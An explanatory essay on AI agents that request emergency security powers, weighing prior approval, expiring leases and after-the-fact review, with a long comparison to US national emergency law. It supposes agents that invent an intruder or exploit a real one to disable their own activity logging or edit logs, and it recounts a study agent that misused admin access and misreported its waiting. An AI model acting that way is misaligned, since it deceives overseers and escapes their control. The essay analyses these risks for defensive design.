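# Granting an AI agent defensive capability first and judging its sincerity afterward

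## What does it mean to grant a capability first and judge the reason later?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal, choosing one action after another. Companies use them to deploy programs, configure firewalls and manage databases, as He and Yu describe in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026). Good security practice is to give an agent only the permissions its routine work needs, but an emergency may require more.

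Suppose an agent guards a company's network. One night, when nobody is awake to check, it reports an intruder on the payroll server and asks for authority to disconnect machines and replace credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in. This authority is a defensive capability, a power that an agent requests in order to meet a threat. Waiting helps the intruder if the report is true. But the steps that lock out an intruder can also lock out the owner, so if the report is false, the agent is asking for the means to cut the staff off from their own systems and hold the only working credentials.

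### Three responses to the request

The company can require prior approval, withholding a capability until someone has judged the reason for the request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a careful version for agents that operate Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers). A gateway suspends the agent's call and shows a human the requester's identity, the rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that call and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. Most changes to live systems require this approval, and the design refuses deletions there altogether. A less detailed prompt gives less protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a person who sees only "allow this action?" cannot tell what authority they are delegating.

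Alternatively, the company can limit what the agent can do without judging whether it is sincere. This motive-blind restriction caps the scope and duration of a capability and keeps it revocable, whatever the agent's reasons. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose such a scheme in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can gain more within bounds set by its owner, but each addition is a lease that expires automatically. In the paper's illustrative settings, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The limits hold whatever the model does, provided that all its actions must pass through the component that issues credentials. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

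Under retrospective review, the company accepts the stated reason for now. It grants the capability at three o'clock, within limits, and at nine someone judges whether the reason was good. The idea is older than language models. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, called it optimistic access control and built a prototype. He described a class of "questionable" actions, between the legitimate and the dangerous, that a user may have good cause to take but normally lacks the privileges for. His example is an employee with a deadline who arrives early, finds the printer configuration broken and cannot find the administrator. An optimistic system lets the employee repair the file, logs the repair, and leaves the administrator to decide later whether it was reasonable. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)* describes the job of access control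 as saying "No", while retroactive security deals with what actually happened and can ignore the many things that might happen.

In practice, retrospective review includes many limits that apply whatever the agent's motive, since it would be reckless to grant unlimited power and review its use only afterward. It adds to these limits a judgment of the agent's reason.

### From claim to consequence

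The procedure begins with a claim, which a reviewer can check more easily later if it is specific. "Suspicious activity on the network" is nearly impossible to prove false, but a reviewer can check "One account logged in to the payroll server from two countries within four minutes, and I need to isolate that server." *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on access control at Google, describes a practice called structured justification. An employee who looks at a customer's payment details attaches the number of the support case, so that software can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened it. This check would be much harder if the employee gave the reason in free text.

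The power granted should then be limited to what the agent's claim calls for. Given the report above, the agent gets power over the payroll server and perhaps its neighbours, but not the rest of the network. Povey added that the system should permit a questionable action only if a compensating action exists that can return the data to a valid state. Disconnecting a server easily meets this condition, but replacing credentials meets it only if the company keeps a way to regain access that the agent cannot tamper with.

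The record from the time of the grant comes next. It covers what the agent knew, what it claimed and what its permissions allowed, and it is preserved before anyone knows the outcome. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a person who contests an agent's action needs to reconstruct who authorised what, on what basis, and which content influenced the decision. The content matters because an attacker can plant instructions in the text an agent reads (prompt injection). The agent's own account of events is weak evidence for the same reason. Parkinson and colleagues want the explanation shown to the owner to come from facts held by the credential issuer, since an injected instruction may control whatever the agent writes. The record also needs enough detail. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry recording that someone opened a session on a powerful interface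 does not show what they did there.

The capability should expire automatically. In the system that He and Yu built, a broker program holds the real credentials and issues temporary ones for single, certified actions. These last 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period available there. An administrator can also revoke pending authority, and in tests the broker was refusing every affected request within 5.2 seconds. Expiry prevents further use, but somebody still has to review whether the earlier use was honest.

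The reviewer must understand the action and be free to give an unwelcome answer, and Barrett and colleagues observe that these two requirements are in tension. A teammate has the context but may be a friend of the person under review, while a hired auditor may want to be hired again. Google leaves most reviews of emergency access to the team concerned, which might go through the past week's cases at its weekly meeting. A wait of several days may be tolerable when reviewing a human engineer, but an agent could replace a great many keys in that time. Designers should therefore account from the start for the review delay, the time between the first use of a capability and a verdict that can stop or correct it.

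Finally, the verdict must have a consequence. Povey's administrator can explain the mistake to the user, punish the user, or withdraw the privilege. Punishment works only on someone who minds it. Earlier schemes for rationing risky access among employees relied on people wanting to avoid an audit, but Parkinson and colleagues remark that "an agent has no fear of audit". Withdrawing the privilege works even on an agent without that fear, at least when the same agent asks for the same power again.

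### Was the threat real, and did the agent believe in it?

By nine o'clock the company's security staff may well know whether there was an intruder. It is tempting to let that answer settle whether the agent was honest, and it doesn't. A sincere claim is a claim of threat that the agent believes and acts on, whether or not the threat is real. A pretextual claim is one that the agent offers to obtain a capability it wants for another reason. ("Believes" is shorthand here. It means that the agent treats the threat as a fact when it chooses its actions, and implies nothing about inner experience.) Sincerity and accuracy can come apart in both directions:

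| | There was an intruder | There was no intruder |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere claim** | The agent detected the intruder and used its new power to shut the intruder out. | The agent mistook an overnight backup for theft of data and isolated the server in good faith. |
| **Pretextual claim** | The agent detected the intruder and used the emergency to disconnect the machine that logs its own activity. | The agent made up the intruder to get the keys. |

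A reviewer who checks only whether there was an intruder will clear an agent that honestly reported a real one and catch an agent that made one up. But the reviewer will also condemn an agent that made an honest mistake and, perhaps worse, clear an agent that exploited a real attack. That agent will get the capability again the next time it asks.

This exploiting agent is difficult to judge because every sentence of its claim may be true, and it may even believe in the threat. Its claim is still a pretext, since the threat is not why it acts. A mismatch between the claim and the agent's actions might reveal this, for example if the intruder was on the payroll server and the agent cut off the logging machine. A reviewer can see the mismatch only if the record keeps the stated purpose next to each action. Even then, an agent could pick actions that serve both ends, such as replacing a password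 that the intruder had stolen and that the agent's supervisors also used to monitor it. The log of actions would look the same under either motive. An agent could also make an insincere report that happens to be accurate, by inventing an intruder on a night when, unknown to it, there is one.

Sincerity does not make a claim reasonable either. A claim is reasonable if the evidence available to the agent supported it, and the power requested should be in some proportion to the danger. The agent that mistook a backup for a theft may have had the backup schedule in its own notes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a similar case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to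 a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was scheming. It seems to have assumed that Alex had the message, although two things it observed showed otherwise. It had also used an administrator's power for something well outside its task.

Such lapses were common in the failures that Wang and colleagues studied. Of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A single instance of a language model annotated each run, which calls for some caution about the figures. The sample also includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents in general overlook contrary evidence, and most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions rather than defend networks. Still, the findings make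 it hard to assume that an agent that means what it reports has also weighed what it saw.

A review therefore has to settle whether the claim was accurate, whether it was sincere, and whether the evidence at the time supported it. An honest agent that reads logs badly needs better tools or less authority, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a liar. Honest error is harder to distinguish from dishonesty in cases of motivated reasoning, where an agent goes against the balance of the evidence to reach a conclusion that permits what it wants to do, and may then sincerely believe that conclusion.

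### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is a computer security practice close to retrospective review. Named after fire alarms kept behind glass, it lets someone override the normal permissions in an emergency and leaves a record for others to audit. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, present it as one answer to a dilemma. Too little access keeps people from doing their jobs, and too much invites breaches. Which risk matters more depends on the setting. Povey thought that accounting systems should stay strict because of fraud, while in health care and other time-critical work it may be better to allow the action and clean up afterward.

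He was also explicit that the arrangement assumes users mostly behave well and seldom need the override, and that an administrator can repair the damage. Barrett and colleagues describe how it decays when people stop taking the audits seriously. Reviewers approve everything, and people use the override every day. Where the reviews work, it is in large part because colleagues who know the job can notice when a teammate keeps using the override to reach an unusual resource they probably don't need. Frequent use for one task can also simply mean that the normal tools lack a safe way to do it.

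Break-glass access in Google's sense bypasses the authorisation system completely, whereas retrospective review as described above starts from a limited grant. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a company that sells data security, recommends much tighter emergency access, with several people approving each request, access that switches itself off after a short period, and immediate alerts to the security team. The automatic shut-off and the alerts would suit the network agent's case well. Requiring several people to approve each request in advance, however, is a form of prior approval, and the approvers may be unavailable at three in the morning.

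### Where current agent designs put the override

Operating systems have long let ordinary users borrow higher privileges for a single task, as with sudo on Unix. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need something comparable, with the language model treated as an untrusted user. They examined four popular open-source agents and found only limited privilege management; one, IronClaw, offered four coarse permissions for its tools. They also expect approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts tend to grant too much.

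Research designs go further, and several treat a gain in power differently from a loss. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy listing the tool calls that a task requires and revises it as the work goes on. A separate solver compares the old and new policies by logic alone to determine whether the revision would allow anything new. Revisions that allow nothing new take effect automatically, and the rest need explicit approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, only 6% of revisions needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

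Shi and colleagues justify this caution by noting that legitimate requests for more power and requests planted by an attacker reach the system through the same channel and are hard to tell apart. The network agent's request to disconnect machines and replace credentials would count as an expansion, so it would wait for the approver. An operator can set the approver to accept every expansion automatically, which would grant the capability first, but someone would still have to build a way to judge the agent's reason afterward.

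He and Yu give agents no access to the credentials for the emergency override. Their broker fails closed, refusing an action when it cannot reach the service that tracks revoked authority. During such an outage, a certified human operator can sign a break-glass override. The broker checks the signature against an emergency policy, and the ledger keeps a permanent entry. This protects the company from an agent that falsely claims an emergency. In the running example, however, an intruder who disrupted the network badly enough to cut off the revocation service would also block the agent's defensive actions until a human woke up and signed an override.

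Official advice is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from several cyber agencies. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want human approval to remain in place for high-impact actions. Taking a payroll server offline would surely qualify. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of many agents, likewise gives people system-wide override powers. They can freeze an agent, release it, and mark a freeze as a false positive. That label records whether an alarm was accurate, but not why anyone raised it.

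*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) offers five modes of human authority over agents that act in the physical world, from confirmation before each action to a "review-only" mode in which people inspect the action afterward. The leases that Parkinson and colleagues propose come even closer to the sequence of limited grant, record and expiry, because an agent can obtain extra authority inside its envelope while no human is awake. They concede that the limits bound the agent's exposure but not the harm, since a disclosure takes seconds. Where misuse can't be undone, they would ban the authority or require approval for each use. Their scheme also includes an audit of the log of grants, which counts how often an agent has leased each permission so that the owner can decide whether to make it permanent. The audit does not check whether the agent had an honest reason for any lease.

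## When is it better to judge afterward than beforehand?

When the network agent reports an intruder at three in the morning, the company could err by waiting until nine and losing whatever the intruder takes in the meantime, or by granting the power at once when there is no intruder. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given that the agent has reported it. Let L be the loss from waiting when the threat is real, and H the harm the agent does before review when it isn't.

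Waiting costs L only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p times L. Granting costs H only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times H. Granting first is better when

pL > (1 − p)H

Suppose that p is 0.9 and L is 100, in thousands of dollars. Waiting then loses 90 on average and granting loses a tenth of H, so granting first wins while H is below 900. Now suppose that L is 100 and H is 400. Granting first wins only if p is above 0.8. More generally, p has to exceed H/(L + H), which rises quickly as the possible harm grows:

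| Harm before review (H), with L = 100 | Granting first wins if p is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.80 |
| 900 | 0.90 |

The comparison assumes that the new power would stop the intruder. If it works only half the time, L should be half as large. L also depends on how long the company would have to wait for a decision. If an on-call engineer can judge the request in five minutes, the company loses very little by asking first.

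It is easy to overestimate p. An agent might notice 99% of intrusions and raise a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. If the network suffers an intrusion one night in a hundred, real and false alarms will be equally common, so p is 0.5. With L at 100 and H at 400, the company should make the agent wait, even though it detects intrusions well.

### Exploited threats, costly reviews and false claims

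So far every real threat has counted in favour of granting first. That is wrong for an agent that uses a real intruder as cover for disconnecting the machine that logs its own activity. Let e be the probability that the threat is real and the agent exploits it, and M the harm it does by exploiting it. Granting first now wins only if

pL > (1 − p)H + eM

With p at 0.9, L at 100 and H at 400, granting was better by 50. If M is also 400, granting becomes the worse choice once e exceeds 0.125, or one request in eight. With a detector that never raised a false alarm, that limit would rise only to one in four.

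The extra term applies only if a person judging the request beforehand would have caught the exploitation. Someone who checks only whether the intruder exists would approve the request at nine, and the company would suffer both the exploitation and the delay.

Review also takes time and money. If judging afterward costs more than judging beforehand, the advantage of granting first shrinks by the difference. In the example without exploitation, that advantage was 50 per request.

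The value of p depends on the policy, which is perhaps the most awkward complication. Suppose nine out of ten requests are about real intruders, and granting all ten prevents 900 units of harm and causes 400. If agents learn that claiming a threat reliably brings new powers, or attackers learn to plant such claims, false requests will multiply while the number of intruders stays the same. With just two more false requests, p drops to 0.75, and granting every request causes 1,200 units of harm while still preventing only 900. A company that measured p while it still required prior approval should therefore expect a lower figure after it relaxes the policy.

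### Shavell's four conditions

Legal economists have long studied a similar choice: whether the state should regulate a dangerous activity in advance or hold people liable for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984), Shavell identified four conditions that bear on the choice: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to administer. He thought existing practice was broadly sensible, because ordinary accidents tend to have features that suit liability, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation.

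Judging afterward is favoured when the agent knows more than the people who would otherwise approve its actions, as when it has read the logs at three in the morning and the company's managers are asleep. But its knowledge is uneven, and it may know a great deal about the login records and nothing about the salaries due to go out at eight. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats this information gap as a version of the problem economists study when one party delegates work to another. Liability deals with the gap by making the informed party bear the harm, which gives it a reason to use what it knows. An agent that bears none of the harm lacks that reason, so it may still use its knowledge badly even if it knows more than anyone else.

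By nine the company also knows more, including what the agent did with the power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes a related case for attending to what happens after harm, because even sophisticated assessment in advance cannot reliably foresee harms that emerge only in use. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the opposing view, held by legal scholars including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, that regulating in advance may prevent harms that a lawsuit could only compensate. Scherer adds that although AI systems may be hard to control once built, this doesn't make their development harder to direct. His point applies to the network agent if it can do irreversible damage.

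Whether it is better to judge afterward depends partly on whether the wrongdoer can pay. Liability makes people careful because they could lose what they own, but an AI agent owns nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* cites injurers' poverty as a reason to regulate. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, lists remedies that include liability for whoever controls the injurer, minimum asset requirements for anyone who takes up the activity, and safety regulation.

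Holding a controlling party liable probably carries over best to AI, since the company that runs the agent, or the vendor that supplies it, has money and can retrain or replace the agent. A minimum-asset requirement could become a rule that no agent may hold a power if its operator couldn't pay for the harm from its misuse. Safety regulation corresponds to restricting agents regardless of their motives.

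Whether it is better to judge afterward depends partly on whether the agent can escape being held to account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two links that a legal remedy needs, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a definite person or organisation. The paper accepts that monitoring and preventive limits are useful. But no preventive system catches everything, and a harmed party can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue.

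Both links are fairly easy to build inside a single company, because the company issues the credentials and knows which agent holds them. Responsibility is harder to settle once outside firms are involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers liability reasonably well suited to harms from products such as consumer robots and self-driving cars, but finds it weakest for governing the development of frontier models, where the dispute is mainly over harm that customers do to third parties. A vendor could similarly dispute liability if an outsider planted the text that led the agent to claim an emergency.

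Even with perfect tracing, an agent's pretext can go unnoticed when there is also a real intruder. Shavell's usual answer to wrongdoers who often escape is a larger penalty for those who are caught, but that does little to deter an agent with nothing to lose.

Judging afterward is clearly cheaper to administer. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows how large the savings can be, using the example of a restaurant fire that would cause $100,000 of harm. A $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $3,000. If an inspector visits every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under the negligence rule, which makes an injurer pay only if it took too little care, a court checks for sprinklers only after a harmful fire. Restaurants install them anyway, because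 going without would mean expected damages of $4,000. Harmful fires then occur at only 1% of restaurants, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

Courts can investigate thoroughly because they investigate so rarely. In the example, inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1,000, but the court's check is worthwhile up to $100,000. This matters for retrospective review because investigating the motive behind an agent's request takes a lot of work. A company that examined every request closely in advance would put much of that work into requests that turned out to be harmless.

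The model depends on harm being visible, though. If the company reviews only the grants after which something broke, it will miss an agent that shut out a real intruder but also quietly disabled its own monitoring. To catch that agent, the company has to review every grant or a random sample, which loses part of the saving. Shavell also notes that an accident can destroy evidence of whether someone took precautions, which makes checking afterward more expensive. An agent that can edit its own logs poses the same problem.

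Reviewing every emergency grant of capability may still be practical if emergencies are rare, but approving every action of a busy agent is harder. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each one, she would lose most of the benefit of delegating. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, let the agent work within them, and then inspect the logs and the agent's justifications to revise the rules.

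Shavell's conditions give mixed support to judging afterward. The agent's knowledge and the cost of administration favor it, but the agent's lack of assets and the chance that a pretext escapes notice are strong reasons not to rely on it alone. Shavell expects societies to use regulation and liability together, and a company does much the same when it caps the agent's power and also judges its reason.

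### Rules and standards

Judging afterward also leaves the agent less certain of what it may do. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content people can know before they act, from standards, whose content a court decides later, when it judges what someone did. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule might permit the network agent to disconnect a server when one account logs in from two countries within five minutes, while a standard might permit this when the evidence of an intrusion is strong enough to justify the disruption.

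Kaplow found that rules usually take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to interpret and apply. Rules therefore suit situations that recur. Suppose engineers need 50 hours to write and test the two-country rule, which software then applies with almost no further work, while judging each incident under the standard takes two hours. The rule saves time after 25 incidents. For a kind of attack that the company sees once in several years, the 50 hours would be wasted, and it makes more sense to let the agent act and then judge the case.

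Rules can also cover too much or too little, as Kaplow discusses. The two-country rule would disconnect a server if an employee's phone routed its traffic through a foreign network, and it would miss an intruder who logged in from the employee's own city. But an agent can check instantly whether the rule applies, whereas under the standard it has to guess how a reviewer will interpret "strong enough". People follow a law more closely when they can easily tell what it requires, and that may well be true of software agents too.

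Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so a rule can be simple or intricate. Timing also distinguishes a rule from prior approval. Both come before the act, but a rule settles a whole class of cases once, while prior approval requires someone to judge each case, much as a standard does.

Sincerity is hard to write into a rule. An agent that knows which conditions unlock a power can claim they are met, unless software that the agent cannot influence checks them. It is therefore better to judge the agent's reason for a request afterward, against a standard, while the outer limits of the power can be rules set beforehand. Engineers can turn parts of the standard into rules as reviews reveal repeated mistakes. For example, if three reviews in a row find that the agent mistook a backup for theft, they can add a check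 of the backup schedule.

### If limits already contain the harm, why judge sincerity?

Someone could accept all this and still see no use for a verdict on sincerity. Suppose the agent's authority covers one server, lasts 20 minutes and leaves the administrators a way back in, so it can cause a loss of at most 10. With L at 100, granting first is better whenever p is above 0.09. The company could tolerate nine false alarms for every real intruder, and it would lose the same amount whether those alarms were honest or not. The authority expires for sincere and insincere agents alike. An inquiry into motive takes hours of skilled work and may reach the wrong answer.

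For a single request with little at stake, the objection seems right, and the company should save itself the trouble. It is weaker when the agent will ask again, because tight limits also restrict how much damage the agent can prevent. Suppose the intruder may have moved from the payroll server to its neighbours. Power over the payroll server alone would prevent 40 of the 100 in losses and could do 50 in harm. Power over the neighbours as well would prevent the full 100 and could do 400 in harm. If p is 0.9, the wide grant is worth 50 on average and the narrow one 31. If p is 0.7, the narrow grant is still worth 13, while the wide one loses 50. The wide grant becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.85. The company therefore needs some idea of how far to trust the agent in order to choose sensible limits, and it has to decide whether to offer the same terms again each time a grant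 expires.

A defender of the objection could reply that this requires only a count of how often the intruder was real. A count is adequate for an honest agent, whose mistakes will probably continue at about the same rate. But an agent with another purpose could report accurately for a year while the company offers it only small powers, and wait to make a false claim until the company offers a large one. The count would also record a success each time the agent exploited a real threat for that purpose. For such an agent, the reason it acted predicts its later behavior better than its record of accuracy does.

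In a similar argument about restaurants, Shavell argues that complying with safety regulations should not protect anyone from a negligence claim, because regulators can't economically examine as many aspects of behaviour as a court can. Similarly, an agent that stayed within its scope and gave up its power on time may still have had a bad reason for asking for it.

A verdict might also deter false claims, as the prospect of damages persuades the restaurants in Shavell's example to install sprinklers. It may not work on the agent itself. Kolt doubts that incentives and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The people behind the agent are easier to influence, and a vendor that could lose a contract over pretextual claims has a reason to test for them before selling the agent.

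The company can also use the verdict to decide what to fix. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying an agent's limits, in translating them into a working system, in the agent's compliance and in the later inspection, and responsibility lies in a different place for each. If a planted instruction produced the claim, the company can close the channel that carried it. If the agent made an honest mistake, better tools for reading logs would help. But if the agent wanted the logging machine disconnected, those tools would only help it make its next pretext more convincing.

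## Do expiry dates and legislative reviews restrain emergency powers?

Legislatures had to decide whether to renew presidents' expiring emergency powers long before companies faced the same decision about software. The United States has about fifty years of experience with this under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares a national emergency under the act gets extra powers at once, and the act relies on an expiry date and regular reviews by Congress to remove them.

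### The design of 1976

Over the twentieth century Congress passed hundreds of laws that took effect only when a president declared an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) reports that a Senate committee identified some 470 such provisions in 1973. The committee had set out to study what would happen if Congress ended the only emergency known to be in force, which Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". It found three more, including one over a 1970 post office strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). These emergencies had remained in force because no rule required anyone to review them.

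The 1976 act ended those emergencies and set terms for new ones. To declare an emergency, a president must send a proclamation to Congress, publish it, and name the laws he intends to use, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). Nobody has to approve the declaration first. It lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. This is a sunset clause, a rule that ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it.

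Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote, so neither a hostile chairman nor a filibuster should be able to prevent a vote. Under the original act, majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies at regular intervals.

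This is close to retrospective review, but Congress had to decide only whether an emergency should continue. The act did not assign anyone to judge whether the president's reason for declaring the emergency was honest.

### What *INS v. Chadha* removed

For seven years, Congress had the power to end an emergency by majority vote. It lost that power when the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives cancelled the suspension under a statute that let either house do so. The Court held that Congress could not cancel suspensions this way, because an act with the force of law has to pass both houses and then go to the president, who may veto it.

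The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both houses that did not go to the president, so the same reasoning applied. In 1985 Congress replaced that procedure with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought it made little practical difference, since a president who disagreed with Congress would produce an impasse either way.

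Legislative review may not restrain a US president's emergency powers. Under the original National Emergencies Act, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency if every member voted. The president, whose power is under review, can now veto that decision, and overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators.

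### Declarations, renewals and missing reviews

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act by June 24, 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). The president declared at least one more in August, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). About half remain in force; The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* lists 48. By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after its declaration.

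In practice Congress treats the six-month reviews as optional, and it has hardly held any. The oldest emergency, over Iran, has been through 94 six-month periods. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed it in two of them, both in 1980, and published letters saying that no vote to end it was warranted. The service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting between then and 2005 to discuss ending any emergency.

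House majorities have also suspended the fast procedure, as they did in 2021 for the COVID-19 emergency. The Senate voted twice in 2022 to end that emergency, by 48 to 47 and then 62 to 36, but the House acted on neither resolution.

The annual expiry date has done little more to restrain emergency powers. Jimmy Carter declared the Iran emergency on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostage crisis that justified the declaration ended in January 1981, but the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends the emergency past its 47th anniversary on different grounds. It says that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. The emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, has followed a similar course. Truthout's *Trump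 Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on why a companion order giving the government sanctions powers never ended: "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

Even a missed deadline may change little. The Brennan Center notes that a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president renewed it late. An emergency declared in 2000 over Russian uranium expired under the one-year rule in 2013, but Barack Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property.

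Presidents have meanwhile declared emergencies more often. They made about seven declarations per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review in August 2025. Donald Trump made 12 in the first 19 months of his second term, counting those on the Brennan Center's list and the August order. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The numbers fit the warning, but they can't show how many declarations were pretexts.

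Some renewals may also reflect support in Congress rather than neglect. In July 2023 the House voted on whether to end five emergencies that supported sanctions, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Between 26 and 30 members voted to end each one, and more than 380 voted to keep it. Congress would probably have approved most of the old sanctions emergencies if it had reviewed them on time.

But approving sanctions is different from believing there is an emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most declarations, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" before a president may freeze foreign assets. Presidents who want to continue sanctions therefore have to continue the emergency, and renewal notices repeat the statutory phrase. A September notice from the White House (2026) applies the phrase to foreign interference in elections, eight years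 after the original declaration. The claim is now so routine that few readers take it literally, which makes a pretext harder to spot.

The procedure may have had some effect as a threat. The first resolution to end an emergency, in October 2005, targeted one that George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation 14 days later, one day before the committee's deadline. The timing suggests that the resolution influenced him, though he may have had other reasons.

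### The border wall

For decades, presidents rarely declared emergencies except to impose sanctions. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts five non-sanctions declarations before 2019, all responding to sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks, that arguably called for immediate action. She sees this pattern change in February 2019, when Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a wall. The declaration activated a law that lets the government spend military construction funds on an emergency.

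Trump told reporters that day, "I didn't need to do this," and added that he would rather build the wall much faster. This suggests that he was using the emergency to get around a decision Congress had just made. Reviewers will seldom get better evidence of a pretext, but it doesn't prove that he saw no danger at the border.

The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed on March 14 by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. In September the Senate passed a second resolution by 54 to 41 and the House by 236 to 174, and he vetoed that as well. The Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second veto, but needed 60 votes.

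Under the original act, the emergency would have ended on March 14, after 27 days. Instead it lasted 23 months, until Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office. The earlier end date is not certain, because some members may have voted more freely knowing that a veto was coming. Still, Congress reviewed the emergency twice and voted to end it both times, but the president kept the power.

### The tariffs of 2025

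Trump tested the act on a larger scale in his second term. In February 2025 he declared emergencies over drugs and migration and imposed tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit, which the country had run every year for about half a century, and imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world. He based the tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs.

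The Senate passed several resolutions against these emergencies in 2025. The House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the February emergencies, so the committee's 15-day deadline could never arrive. The majority later did the same for the April emergency. No resolution against the tariffs had become law by the time the courts settled the matter.

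Importers had more success in court, though it took most of a year. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 and an appeals court agreed in August, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 act does not authorize tariffs. Trump signed an order that day ending the tariffs.

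By then importers had paid well over $100 billion. The Supreme Court left refunds to the lower courts, and in March the Court of International Trade ordered customs officials to recalculate the duties without the emergency tariffs. Officials began taking claims through a new system in April. Refunds go to the companies that paid the duties, but they do not reopen businesses that closed in the meantime. Shoppers who paid higher prices have no claim on the customs service.

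The court decided what the statute allowed, so it did not have to decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency or whether Trump believed it was. It enforced a limit on scope, which is usually much easier to judge than motive. The declaration remained in force, and according to the Brennan Center, Trump continued it for another year on March 24, 2026, a month after he lost the power he had declared the emergency to obtain.

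### South Korea, December 2024

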